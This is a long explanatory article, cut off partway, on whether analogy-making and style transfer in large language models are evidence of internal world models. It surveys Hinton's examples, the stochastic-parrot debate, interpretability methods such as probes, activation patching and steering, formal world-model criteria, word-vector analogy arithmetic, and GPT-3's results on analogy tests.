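# Analogy-making and style transfer in large language models as evidence of an internal world model

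## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. With enough training text, such models acquire abilities that nobody programmed into them, including analogy-making and style transfer. Making an analogy means mapping one situation onto another by matching the relations within them, not their surface features. Style transfer means rewriting a text in a different manner, such as that of a named author, while keeping what it says. Both abilities have become evidence in a long dispute. Some researchers take them as a sign that the models hold internal abstractions, or even a world model, which is an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the text. Others think that statistics over surface patterns would produce the same answers.

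Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, likes to illustrate analogy by recounting how he asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. He told Steven Bartlett, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, that the model could not search the web at the time. By his account, GPT-4 first set aside the differences in time scale and energy, and then answered that both are chain reactions. A compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and an atom bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more of them. Bartlett could not answer the same question. Hinton tells much the same story in Sana's podcast episode *Geoffrey Hinton*, and both times he paraphrases the answer.

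Hinton gives an example of style transfer in On the Media's radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He describes asking ChatGPT for an account of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. The account ended by saying that all socks are "endowed with certain inalienable rights by their manufacturer", where the Declaration has "their Creator". Hinton takes the substitution as understanding by analogy, since the manufacturer is to socks as God is to people.

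Strictly, the sock piece is composition in a borrowed style, since there was no earlier text whose content had to be preserved. A case from the same period is closer to true style transfer. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research had an early GPT-4 write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a scene from a Shakespeare play. The standard proof, Euclid's, is that multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding one gives a number that must have a prime factor missing from the list. The scene has to include every step of the proof to succeed, however good the verse is. Models have improved enormously since then, and these examples matter now because of the inference that people drew from them.

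### The argument in three premises

People seldom write that inference out. In full it goes like this:

1. Models succeed at analogies and style transfer on cases they have not seen.
2. Such success requires an internal abstraction, meaning a representation of what several cases share that stays the same when their surface details change.
3. Such an abstraction is a world model, or part of one.

If all three premises are true, these models have at least part of a world model. But the premises are different kinds of claim, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

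Whether a case is unseen depends on the training text, which the makers of leading models mostly do not disclose. Hinton's remark about the web rules out GPT-4 looking up the answer, but some science teacher may already have compared compost with a bomb in print. Novelty is also a matter of degree, since a new wording of a known comparison is a weaker test than a comparison nobody has made before.

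Premise 2 depends on the word "requires". Many people who find the argument attractive would settle for "makes likely", but then the conclusion is only as strong as the case against rival explanations. Premise 3 depends on what counts as a world model, and formal criteria for that differ considerably. It also means something different for each ability. The compost heap analogy involves heat and neutrons, which are part of the physical world, but a world model behind Shakespeare's style would have to represent something about the writer who produced the text. Premise 3 could therefore be true for analogy-making and false for style transfer.

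### Analogy as a match of relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the standard account of analogy in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Her worked example compares an atom with the solar system. The account distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object, from relations, which link two or more. Being yellow and being hot are attributes of the sun. The sun attracts the planet and is more massive than it, and the planet revolves around the sun; these are relations. The analogy maps the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. It carries over the relations and discards the attributes, so it does not imply that the nucleus is yellow.

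People don't carry over every relation, though. They leave out the fact that the sun is hotter than the planet. Gentner explains this with a principle she calls systematicity, which is that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations such as cause. Attraction and the difference in mass together explain why the planet revolves, so people carry them over together, while the temperature difference isn't part of that explanation.

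Her scheme fits the compost heap well. In their simplest form, both processes obey dx/dt = kx, where x is the amount of heat in the heap or the number of neutrons in the chain reaction, and k sets the speed. In both, the more there is, the faster it grows. The two cases share the form of the equation but have hugely different values of k, which is the difference in time scale mentioned in GPT-4's answer. An internal abstraction of a chain reaction would be something in the network that represents this form whether the text is about manure or uranium. The theory also suggests testing for one by changing the surface details while keeping the relations, or by making the two favor different answers, and seeing which of them the model's answer follows.

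### Style as analogy

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought style was more than a matter of surface, and his Letter Spirit project, developed with Gary McGraw and others, shows why. The task is to take one or a few lowercase letters in an invented style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. To remove the need for drawing skill, the project builds every letter by choosing from 56 short line segments on a grid three points wide and seven high.

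This amounts to a proportional analogy, "A is to B as C is to D", in which D must be supplied. Here, a plain *f* is to this odd *f* as a plain *t* is to the *t* the designer must draw. Suppose the odd *f* has no crossbar. The designer can leave the crossbar off the *t* too, but an *o* has no crossbar, so the designer must decide what the omission meant. It could be a ban on horizontal strokes or a habit of leaving out the part that readers rely on most, and each interpretation gives a different *o*. The style is a description of the designer's choices that is abstract enough to apply to letters with different parts.

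The same form of analogy applies to prose, with sentences in place of letters. A plain report is to a given author's version of it as another plain report is to a text not yet written. The new text must carry over the authorship style, the combination of word choice, syntax, tone and organisation that marks one writer's texts. Hinton's sock example can be seen as a small Letter Spirit problem, in which the manufacturer corresponds to the missing crossbar.

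Hofstadter's view describes what thorough style transfer would require, but a convincing imitation may require less. Letter Spirit starts from a seed of one letter or a few, which is too small a sample to learn much from by counting frequencies. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on many copies of Shakespeare's complete works and centuries of parody, and a few uses of "thou" and "doth" will persuade most readers. Even "manufacturer" appears near "socks" in text that has nothing to do with theology.

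### Hinton's case for abstraction

Hinton argues that large language models form abstractions because they have to store a great deal of knowledge in relatively few connections. He told Neil deGrasse Tyson, in another interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that a big model has roughly a trillion connections, about one per cent of the number in a human brain, but gets thousands of times more experience than a person does. The efficient way to store that much knowledge, he told Bartlett, is to find everything that is a chain reaction, encode the basic idea once, and then encode how the cases differ.

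Suppose a model has to store n chain reactions, and a full description of each takes L units of memory. Storing them separately takes nL units. Storing the common pattern once, in S units, plus a short note of d units for each case takes S + nd, which is less whenever S < n(L − d). With the invented values n = 20, L = 100, d = 30 and S = 200, memory use falls from 2,000 units to 800. This saving doesn't depend on anyone having pointed out the likeness, so Hinton expects models to contain many analogies that no person has noticed, and he expects creativity to come from them.

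This is a strong argument for some shared structure, but a weaker one for the structure a physicist would pick. Training rewards any regularity that helps predict text, and explanations of runaway processes share phrasing ("the more there is, the faster it goes") as well as physics. A network can also cope with limited capacity by losing detail. Hinton himself told Tyson that chatbots do not store strings of words but make up plausible versions on request, often with details wrong. The argument also does not establish when GPT-4 made the link. Hinton believes it did so during training, but it could also have made the comparison while answering, using separate knowledge about compost and bombs.

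Hinton also has a shorter argument: to be really good at predicting the next word, a system has to understand what is being said, and "that's the only way". The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*. Gelman writes that in research meetings he often answers colleagues by loose association, with one problem reminding him of another. His answers are often useful, even though he understands the matter only shallowly when he gives them. Careful reasoning feels different to him and accomplishes different things. One of his readers asked how Hinton could know that understanding is the *only* way, and the same question applies to "requires" in premise 2. But Gelman's evidence is introspection, and he can stop and think hard when association fails. It shows that some good continuations need only shallow understanding, though harder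 ones may need more.

### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument on the other side is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. Since intents concern things outside language, and a model trained on text alone receives only expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn M, however much text it is trained on.

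Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other castaway describes her new coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply used to follow similar messages and she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the deception must fail at this point. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear message.

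The position's slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrases it, a stochastic parrot joins linguistic forms based on probabilistic patterns, without any reference to meaning.

The bear example wrongly predicted how models would behave, since any current chatbot will give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. This counts only partly against the octopus argument, because training has changed too. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form, for example from photographs, reading tests with marked answers, or unit tests for computer code. Leading models now learn from images, human ratings and the results of running programs, so the strict argument covers few of them.

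Bender and Koller accept that a network's internal representations capture semantic similarity, which they call a weak reflection of meaning. Their octopus may well work out that mangos and coconuts are interchangeable in many messages, which is already a modest internal abstraction, but it cannot connect that abstraction to fruit. The octopus example therefore challenges premise 3, the step from abstraction to world. The experiments they review challenge premise 2. For example, Niven and Kao tested BERT, a 2018 Google model, on argument comprehension. Its impressive score dropped to chance once they added altered examples in which the telltale words no longer gave away the answer.

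Recent replies dispute different parts of this argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that researchers can map the word representations of language models onto those of vision models, accurately enough to retrieve a visual concept from text alone. Similarities among words apparently follow the same pattern as similarities among things seen, so text carries more of the world's structure than the octopus story suggests, although someone with access to both sets of representations still has to fit the map. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the disagreement to the theory of meaning. If meaning is only reference, the octopus has none. If it also includes what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents the thing it refers to, then a model's representations can arguably carry some meaning.

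The most direct test is behavioural. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used tasks resembling invented languages, in which following the meaning of an instruction conflicts with familiar word patterns. Across three families of rules, the models shifted in the direction the meaning predicted, and at least one model clearly followed each rule, though familiar patterns still had a strong influence. This is evidence against the view that models have only surface statistics. The paper calls its result an existence proof of abstraction and does not claim to have found human-equivalent understanding. But it infers the abstraction from outputs, and premise 2 would be better supported by direct evidence of the abstraction inside the model.

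### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Similar words get similar vectors. In a talk quoted in Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power*, Hinton says the vector for "Tuesday" ends up close to the one for "Wednesday" and far from the one for "although". In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he describes a word's meaning to Mounk as a large set of active features, which for "cat" include being animate, hairy, and about the size of a breadbox. He treats each feature as one neuron, but in real models a feature is more often a direction in the vector space, spread over many neurons.

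The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. A layer adds to the vector it receives. At each token position,

x(next) = x + a + m,

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from a small network that works on each position separately. This running vector, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. It compares a vector computed at the current position with one from each earlier position, converts the similarity scores into weights that sum to one, and brings over a correspondingly weighted mixture of what those positions hold. Hinton singled out this comparison of vectors in an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024) as something that makes a big difference to what neural networks can do.

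After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. So if the text is "Paris is to France as Rome is to", whatever the network has extracted about the first pair must reach the final position before the network can output "Italy". The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every input, whereas the connection strengths, or weights, stay fixed after training.

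### Probes, patching and steering

Researchers use three tools on activations, and the conclusions they license are easy to confuse.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they carry particular information. For example, researchers might collect residual-stream vectors from several hundred passages, label each passage by whether it describes a chain reaction, and fit a rule of the form w·x + b > 0. If a probe fitted on passages about bombs also works on passages about compost, the network represents the two alike in at least one respect, though that respect may be as trivial as shared vocabulary. Researchers keep probes simple because a complicated probe may solve the problem by itself. Even a successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found.

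Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see how the output changes. For example, the right answer to "Paris is to France as Rome is to" is "Italy", and the right answer to "Paris is to French as Rome is to" is "Italian". A researcher could copy the activations at the final position, in one layer, from the second run into the first. If the answer switches to "Italian", those activations carry information that determines which relation the network applies. This is causal evidence, though only for these prompts, and it shows where the information is but not how the network encodes it. If the answer doesn't change, that is only weak evidence against use, because another component may carry the same information. Patching may also put the network in a state that no real text would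 produce.

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its output towards some property. A common method is to subtract the average activations on plain passages from the average on Shakespearean ones. The resulting vector v is then added to each activation x while the model writes, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output turns Elizabethan, adding the vector is enough to produce the style, but the model may not rely on that direction when it imitates Shakespeare without steering. The vector may also mix deeper habits of composition with words like "thou" and "doth", and a large α tends to ruin the text. The experimenter has to check separately whether a steered scene still contains Euclid's proof.

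## What would count as a world model, and do word-vector analogies qualify?

Premise 3 equates an internal abstraction with a world model, or part of one, but researchers use "world model" for anything from a crude map to an inner simulation of physics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out criteria that experimenters can test. Their definition is deliberately weak and concerns a network's internals, not its performance. A program that looks up the next tic-tac-toe board in a table of all move sequences never makes a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say it has a model of the game.

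### The definition

The definition starts from a world W, which can be anything that produces data. In Li and colleagues' example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the state of a real living room. An observation function α (alpha) turns the world into data X. Here α is the robot's camera and X is the image it records. The network computes a function f that turns the image into an output Y, which here is a set of commands to the motors.

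To look inside the network, cut it in two at some layer. The first stage, f₁, turns the data into activations, and the second stage, f₂, turns the activations into the output. If Z is the space of possible activations at the cut, the whole chain is

W → X → Z → Y,

and its three steps are α, f₁ and f₂. In a transformer, Z could be the residual stream at all token positions after, say, the twentieth layer.

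The world model M is a simplified version of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. A person standing in the room could mark that position on the plan, and φ (phi) is the function that does this, from W to M. A second function, g, reads the position from the network's activations. Z contains the world model M if the two agree:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

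Real networks satisfy this only approximately. Li and colleagues treat an approximate match as evidence of a world model that explains part of what the network does. The rest may come from rules of thumb, as researchers found in networks that play the board game Othello.

Both φ and g have to be simple. If g could be any function, a researcher could take whatever g computed from the activations and call the result M. A complicated g, like any complicated probe, could also compute M itself instead of reading it from the activations. So g is usually linear or reads off a single neuron. φ's simplicity is harder to define, because nobody has a mathematical description of something like a living room. Li and colleagues require only that a person can understand φ, which in practice often means relying on human labellers' judgments. They concede that this is vague for notions such as whether a remark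 is socially toxic. Most descriptions of style are vague in the same way.

### Keeping out the trivial cases

The definition alone admits many uninteresting cases, so the paper adds conditions. A world model is *learned* only if the data did not already contain it in an equally simple form. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's camera hung from the ceiling and showed the robot as one bright dot on a dark floor. The robot's position would then be a weighted sum of the pixel values. A linear probe would find the position in the activations, but it would also find it in the image, so the world model would not count as learned. Formally, there must be no simple function h for which h(x) = g(f₁(x)), where "simple" means the same thing for h as for g.

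Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change by a fixed rule. Suppose such a system has three variables, and an observer records a single number at each step. Under mild conditions, seven successive readings (2 × 3 + 1) already contain the full state of the system in a smoothly distorted form. A network that predicts the next reading could therefore represent all three variables just by retaining recent readings, so finding those variables in the network would not show that it had inferred a hidden world.

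A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output either. A network that somebody has trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable will have sentiment somewhere in its activations, because the task forces it to. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

Finally, a world model is *causal* if the second stage of the network uses it. A successful probe does not establish this, since the activations might encode the robot's position in one half of their coordinates while f₂ uses only the other half. The formal condition requires M to determine some aspect A of the output, such as whether the robot turns left. Li and colleagues also define a "complete" version, in which M determines the entire output, but they expect this only in small artificial tasks such as arithmetic with a fixed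 modulus. For general-purpose systems, they speculate that the best possible result is a local world model, which holds only for some range of inputs.

### The sentiment neuron

Their worked example comes from 2017, when Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text step by step and carries a running memory. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, accurately enough to be a state-of-the-art sentiment classifier by itself.

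Under the definition, W is the world in which people buy things, have feelings about them and write reviews. The observation function α is the writing and collecting of those reviews, X is their text, and Y is the next character. Z contains the neurons' activations, and M is the writer's sentiment. The function φ is a human labeller's judgment of the review, and g is simple because it depends on only one of the activations.

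The neuron is emergent, because a single next character carries almost no information about whether the reviewer liked the product. It is also causal, because the network wrote text that human labellers judged negative when Radford and his colleagues fixed the neuron at zero, and positive when they fixed it at one. It is far from complete, since sentiment alone seldom determines the next letter. One later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction, though Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

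The "learned" condition is harder to judge here. Since g reads one coordinate of Z, the matching h may read only one character of the review, which won't reveal the sentiment. On that strict reading, the model is learned. But if h could be a weighted count of words, adding points for "excellent" and subtracting them for "refund", it would recover a fair amount of sentiment directly from the text. The network would then get credit only for the sentiment that the count misses, as in "I expected it to be excellent".

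It is also unclear what the neuron models. Li and colleagues describe it as a model of the writer's state of mind, but the labellers read only the text that the network read. Their labels therefore can't show whether a reviewer was pleased or was paid by the seller to sound pleased. The same doubt will arise for authorship style, where the text shows habits and the writer behind them has to be inferred.

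### Maps, orreries and simulators

Under this definition a world model can be completely static, but many people use the term more narrowly. Quanta Magazine describes a world model as a miniature of the environment that an AI system can use to try out predictions and decisions before it acts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) discusses a scheme by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that sorts world models by function. A renderer predicts what an agent will observe, a simulator models how the state of the world changes, and a planner chooses actions. All of these predict or act, so a floor plan with a dot on it would not qualify.

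Jacob Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, argues that being a model is a matter of degree, and he orders models by the questions people can answer with them. With a map of the solar system, for example, someone can work out how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury is, even if nobody has written that answer down. The map can't be used to predict the date of the next eclipse, but an orrery can, because it is a clockwork model whose planets move when somebody turns a crank. The orrery has the actual orbits built into its gears, so it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A physical simulation can show this and handle any other counterfactual, but it is much harder to build and run. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, a post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, places a look-up table of memorised answers below the map.

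In 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and thought they could move up when they had tools or room to write out intermediate steps. Leading models now routinely have both, so his placement probably understates what a whole system can do. It may still be about right for what the network represents in a single pass, before it has written anything.

Researchers can test for the dynamic kind of model without examining the network's internals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues consider worlds that move between a finite number of states by fixed rules, as board games do. Their measures take inspiration from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two histories lead to equivalent states exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A network that tracks the state should therefore accept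 the same continuations after histories that lead to equivalent states. Such a test can show that a network lacks a world model, but a sufficiently large look-up table would pass it, so criteria about the network's internals are needed as well.

An abstract relation fits the map sense of a world model well. For a prompt about Paris and France, M could be the relation between them, with "capital of" and "largest city of" among its possible values, and M can be static. The chain reaction in Hinton's compost example is richer because it describes how something changes over time. A map would put compost heaps and atom bombs in the same class. An orrery would also represent how heat builds up from a given starting state, and a simulator would cover what happens if someone soaks the heap or removes half the neutrons. GPT-4's answer that both are chain reactions requires only a map.

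Style also fits the map sense most easily. M would be a set of habits, or a text's position among possible styles, much as the sentiment neuron places a review between pleased and displeased. Turning Euclid's proof into a Shakespeare scene looks like a counterfactual question about what Shakespeare would have done with it, but a good map of his habits might be enough to answer it. The "learned" condition needs care because a prompt that says "in the style of Shakespeare" already names the writer, so a probe that finds his identity in the activations has found only what the user typed.

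### King minus man plus woman

Evidence that networks represent relations predates transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a small network that learns one fixed vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. They noticed that the difference between two words' vectors was often roughly the same for pairs with the same relation, which suggested a way to solve proportional analogies by arithmetic.

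Take four words and two invented coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for femaleness:

man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 3), king = (5, 1), queen = (5, 3).

Then king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 3) = (5, 3), which is exactly queen. The four points form a parallelogram, and the step from man to woman, (0, 2), is the same as the step from king to queen.

Real word vectors have a few hundred coordinates, none of which has a label, and the sum practically never lands on a word. The method therefore picks the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. For a question of the form "a is to a\* as b is to what?", it returns the word x with the largest value of

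cos(x, a\* − a + b),

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

A small change to the example makes the method fail. If woman moves to (1, 2) and queen to (5, 4), the two steps still point the same way but differ in length. Now king − man + woman is (5, 2). Its cosine is 0.96 with queen and 0.98 with king, so the method returns king. Standard software avoids this by excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers. In a vocabulary of four words, that leaves only queen, so the method would return queen whatever the step from man to woman was.

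### What the barred words hide

The invented example exaggerates only slightly. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested word2vec vectors on Mikolov's own questions, whose 14 categories range from capitals and currencies to plurals and comparatives. When he allowed any word as an answer, including those in the question, the method returned b, the last word in the question, 93 per cent of the time and a\*, the second word, another 5 per cent.

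With the three words excluded, the method answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly. To test how much the arithmetic contributed, Linzen ignored a and a\* and returned the nearest neighbour of b. This gave about 24 per cent overall and 70 per cent for plurals, presumably because "bananas" lies close to "banana" anyway. When he subtracted the step instead of adding it, he still got 45 per cent of the plurals right.

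He also reversed the questions. If a relation is a constant step, it should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 69 to 17 per cent for American cities and their states. Geometry helps to explain this. Chicago and Springfield are both in Illinois, so if the step from city to state were always the same, the two cities would need identical vectors. If a relation holds both ways, as "is married to" does, its step would have to equal its own negative and so be zero. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the parallelogram method with people's judgments of how similar two relations are. The method matched these judgments better for some relations than for others, and they attributed its deeper limits to geometric constraints like these.

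*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) examines how the ban on answering with a word from the question affected claims that word vectors are prejudiced. Other researchers had cited "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" as evidence of sexism in the vectors. The software could not have answered "computer programmer", because that term was in the question, and when Nissim and colleagues lifted the ban, it gave that answer. Likewise, its answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to" changed from "gynecologist" to "doctor". They argue that these analogies are a poor way to measure prejudice in word vectors, though they do not deny that the vectors encode it. Lifting the ban also cut accuracy on Mikolov's questions from 74 to 21 per cent, or from 75 to 47 per cent for a variant of the method that multiplies similarities instead of adding them.

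Barring the question's own words is a reasonable rule for a quiz. As Linzen remarks, a person who understood the task would not answer "king" either. But the rule accounts for part of the success, and that part is not evidence of how the vectors encode relations. The rule does not account for all of the success, because the arithmetic beat his baselines in every category. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as "bad" and "worst", so most of the success there must have come from the step itself.

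### The same sum without a network

What remains might come from the text itself. Word2vec learns from nothing except which words occur near which, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg with connecting its vectors, in 2014, to a compressed table of such co-occurrences. Each entry in the table is the logarithm of how often two words occur together compared with chance:

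log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Here are some invented entries, with logarithms to base 2:

| | near "throne" | near "she" |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | −1 |
| woman | 0 | 2 |
| king | 3 | −1 |
| queen | 3 | 2 |

The 3 means that "king" occurs near "throne" eight times as often as chance would predict, and the −1 means that "man" occurs near "she" half as often. Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" and adding the row for "woman" gives (3, −1) − (0, −1) + (0, 2) = (3, 2), which is the row for "queen". This calculation involves no neural network. The analogy works because being royal multiplies the chance of a nearby "throne" by eight for men and women alike, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

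For this reason, Li and colleagues use word vectors as their main warning about the "learned" condition. They point out that GloVe, another well-known set of word vectors, performed only slightly better than plain linear compressions of the counts. They also note that a full table of counts has so many columns that *some* linear function of it will fit almost anything, so such a fit would prove nothing. But the few directions along which the counts vary most already separate countries from capitals and men from women.

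Whether the condition fails depends on what we take the data X to be. If X is the table of counts, the network has done little more than compress it. If X is the raw text, training has also done the counting, which no linear function of a single sentence can do, although a spreadsheet could.

### Why the analogies come out straight

The invented table was convenient, since royalty had exactly the same effect on both sexes. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why real text is often close to that. In their theory a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, feminine or masculine, noun or adjective. The central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The rate at which two words occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor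 per attribute:

P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_d,

where each F depends only on whether words i and j have that one attribute.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Korchinski and colleagues show that the resulting table has at most d + 1 independent dimensions, however many words it covers. With 20 attributes there could be about a million words, but 21 dimensions would describe the table completely. Vectors that compress the table must then vary linearly with the attributes, so whenever the attributes of four words form a parallelogram, their vectors do too. The analogies are exact in this idealised language and approximate on counts from Wikipedia, where they work better with logarithms than with raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

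The theory also explains the puzzling earlier finding that analogies such as king and queen still work even if someone deletes from the training data every co-occurrence of the paired words (king with queen, man with woman). In a table of N words, this deletion alters one entry in each row, while an attribute like gender affects every entry. The strength of the attribute's pattern grows in proportion to N, but the damage grows only with the square root of N. For a million words, the ratio of pattern to damage is about a thousand to one. When Korchinski and colleagues made the deletions in their Wikipedia counts, accuracy hardly dropped.

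This result matters for premise 2. The arithmetic works without the fact that "king" and "queen" appear together, so the vectors can't simply be storing that fact. They represent something that queens, women and actresses have in common across the whole vocabulary. That is an internal abstraction by any reasonable standard, and it comes from counting neighbouring words. In word vectors the abstraction is a summary of the surface statistics, so finding one does not rule out the other, though people who argue about language models usually treat them as rival explanations. The theory does not account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes that only make sense within a category. It also deals only with single words, whereas Gentner's analogies match whole systems of relations.

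Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the approach from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones such as time and place. Researchers had found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, which looks like an inner calendar. Karkada and colleagues observe that how often two months occur together in text depends almost entirely on the interval between them: March is to May as October is to December. They prove that when this holds, the word vectors consist of sines and cosines of the time of year. The slowest pair, for month t from 1 to 12, is

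(cos 2πt/12, sin 2πt/12),

and these points lie on a circle. Faster waves add ripples to it. They found the predicted shapes both in word vectors from Wikipedia and inside large language models.

The circle also reappears when every instance of two months occurring together is deleted from the counts, because thousands of other words are seasonal, with "ski" appearing near "December" and "beach" near "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the argument to other kinds of symmetry and recovers the circle as one case. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* reaches a related conclusion for networks that predict the next token. In its simplified setting, concepts emerge as the main directions of variation in the training statistics.

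### A control for claims about maps

If counts contain this much, they should serve as a control whenever a probe recovers facts about the world from a language model. The best-known example is from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who trained linear probes on Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta. The probes recovered the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, and Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *muddles about models* that the recovered map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic, and that correlations with what people write about a city are no substitute for a map.

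In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis as a control, using fixed word vectors in place of Llama-2's activations. The data were the same, nearly 40,000 places and a similar number of people. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The word vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, against about 0.9 for Llama-2, and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, against about 0.8. Part of the gap arose because one name can refer to several places or people. With fixed vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which distinguish one Springfield from another, the scores rose to about 0.8 on both tasks, which on dates matched the smallest Llama-2.

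Llama-2 was still much more accurate on places, with a typical error of about 760 kilometres, against 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors. But most of its advantage over ordinary word vectors came from assigning a place to the right country or a person to the right century, and word associations carry plenty of that kind of information. Within a country, even Llama-2 put places in only a rough order. In a harder test, the probe was fitted without one continent and then used to locate places there. Every set of vectors, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the missing continent's average position. If the network stored anything like latitude and longitude in linear form, the probe should have worked there too.

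Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. His comparison covers what a probe can read, not experiments that alter activations. He also ran a test relevant to tone, an element of style, using short stories about characters feeling one of twelve emotions, written under an instruction never to name the emotion. Averages of word vectors, which ignore word order, identified the emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with 8 per cent for uniform guessing. So a probe that detects melancholy in a language model's activations may be detecting words associated with melancholy.

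### How the word vectors fare

By the basic definition, word vectors contain world models of the map kind, at least for relations that behave like a constant step. A simple function can compute from a word's vector whether the word is feminine or names a capital. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* likewise classes the spaces that arise from word co-occurrence as map-like. Word vectors do much worse on the further conditions. They fail the "learned" condition if the data are co-occurrence counts. They may also fail the "emergent" condition, because word2vec computes its scores for neighbouring words as a linear function of the vector, and one can usually recover the vector from those scores.

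Whether a direction in word2vec's vector space has a causal role depends on the output being considered. Moving a vector in the feminine direction will change the neighbours that word2vec predicts, so the direction matters for the network's own task. It has no causal role in solving analogies, because the network does not solve them. The experimenter chooses the three words, subtracts and adds their vectors, searches the vocabulary and excludes unwanted answers. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* raises the more general problem that maps and orreries are useful only to someone who can consult them, and that it is unclear what does the consulting inside a brain or a network. With word2vec, a person does it. A transformer has to complete the analogy itself, and researchers have found some transformers performing similar vector additions in their own layers.

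## How well do language models draw analogies when memorised answers are no help?

Premise 1 is that models succeed at analogies they have not seen. Four-word analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" test this poorly, because most of the word pairs are common in print and the geometry of word vectors can supply much of the answer. The debate has therefore centred on problems that researchers build from letters, digits and short stories, and on how models perform when researchers change the usual conventions.

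### GPT-3 against the students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared people, mostly undergraduates, with a late-2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had no special training for the tasks. One task, the digit matrices, imitates in text a well-known picture test of intelligence, Raven's Progressive Matrices. A simple matrix has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, and the answer is 6. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, though the best student solved every problem.

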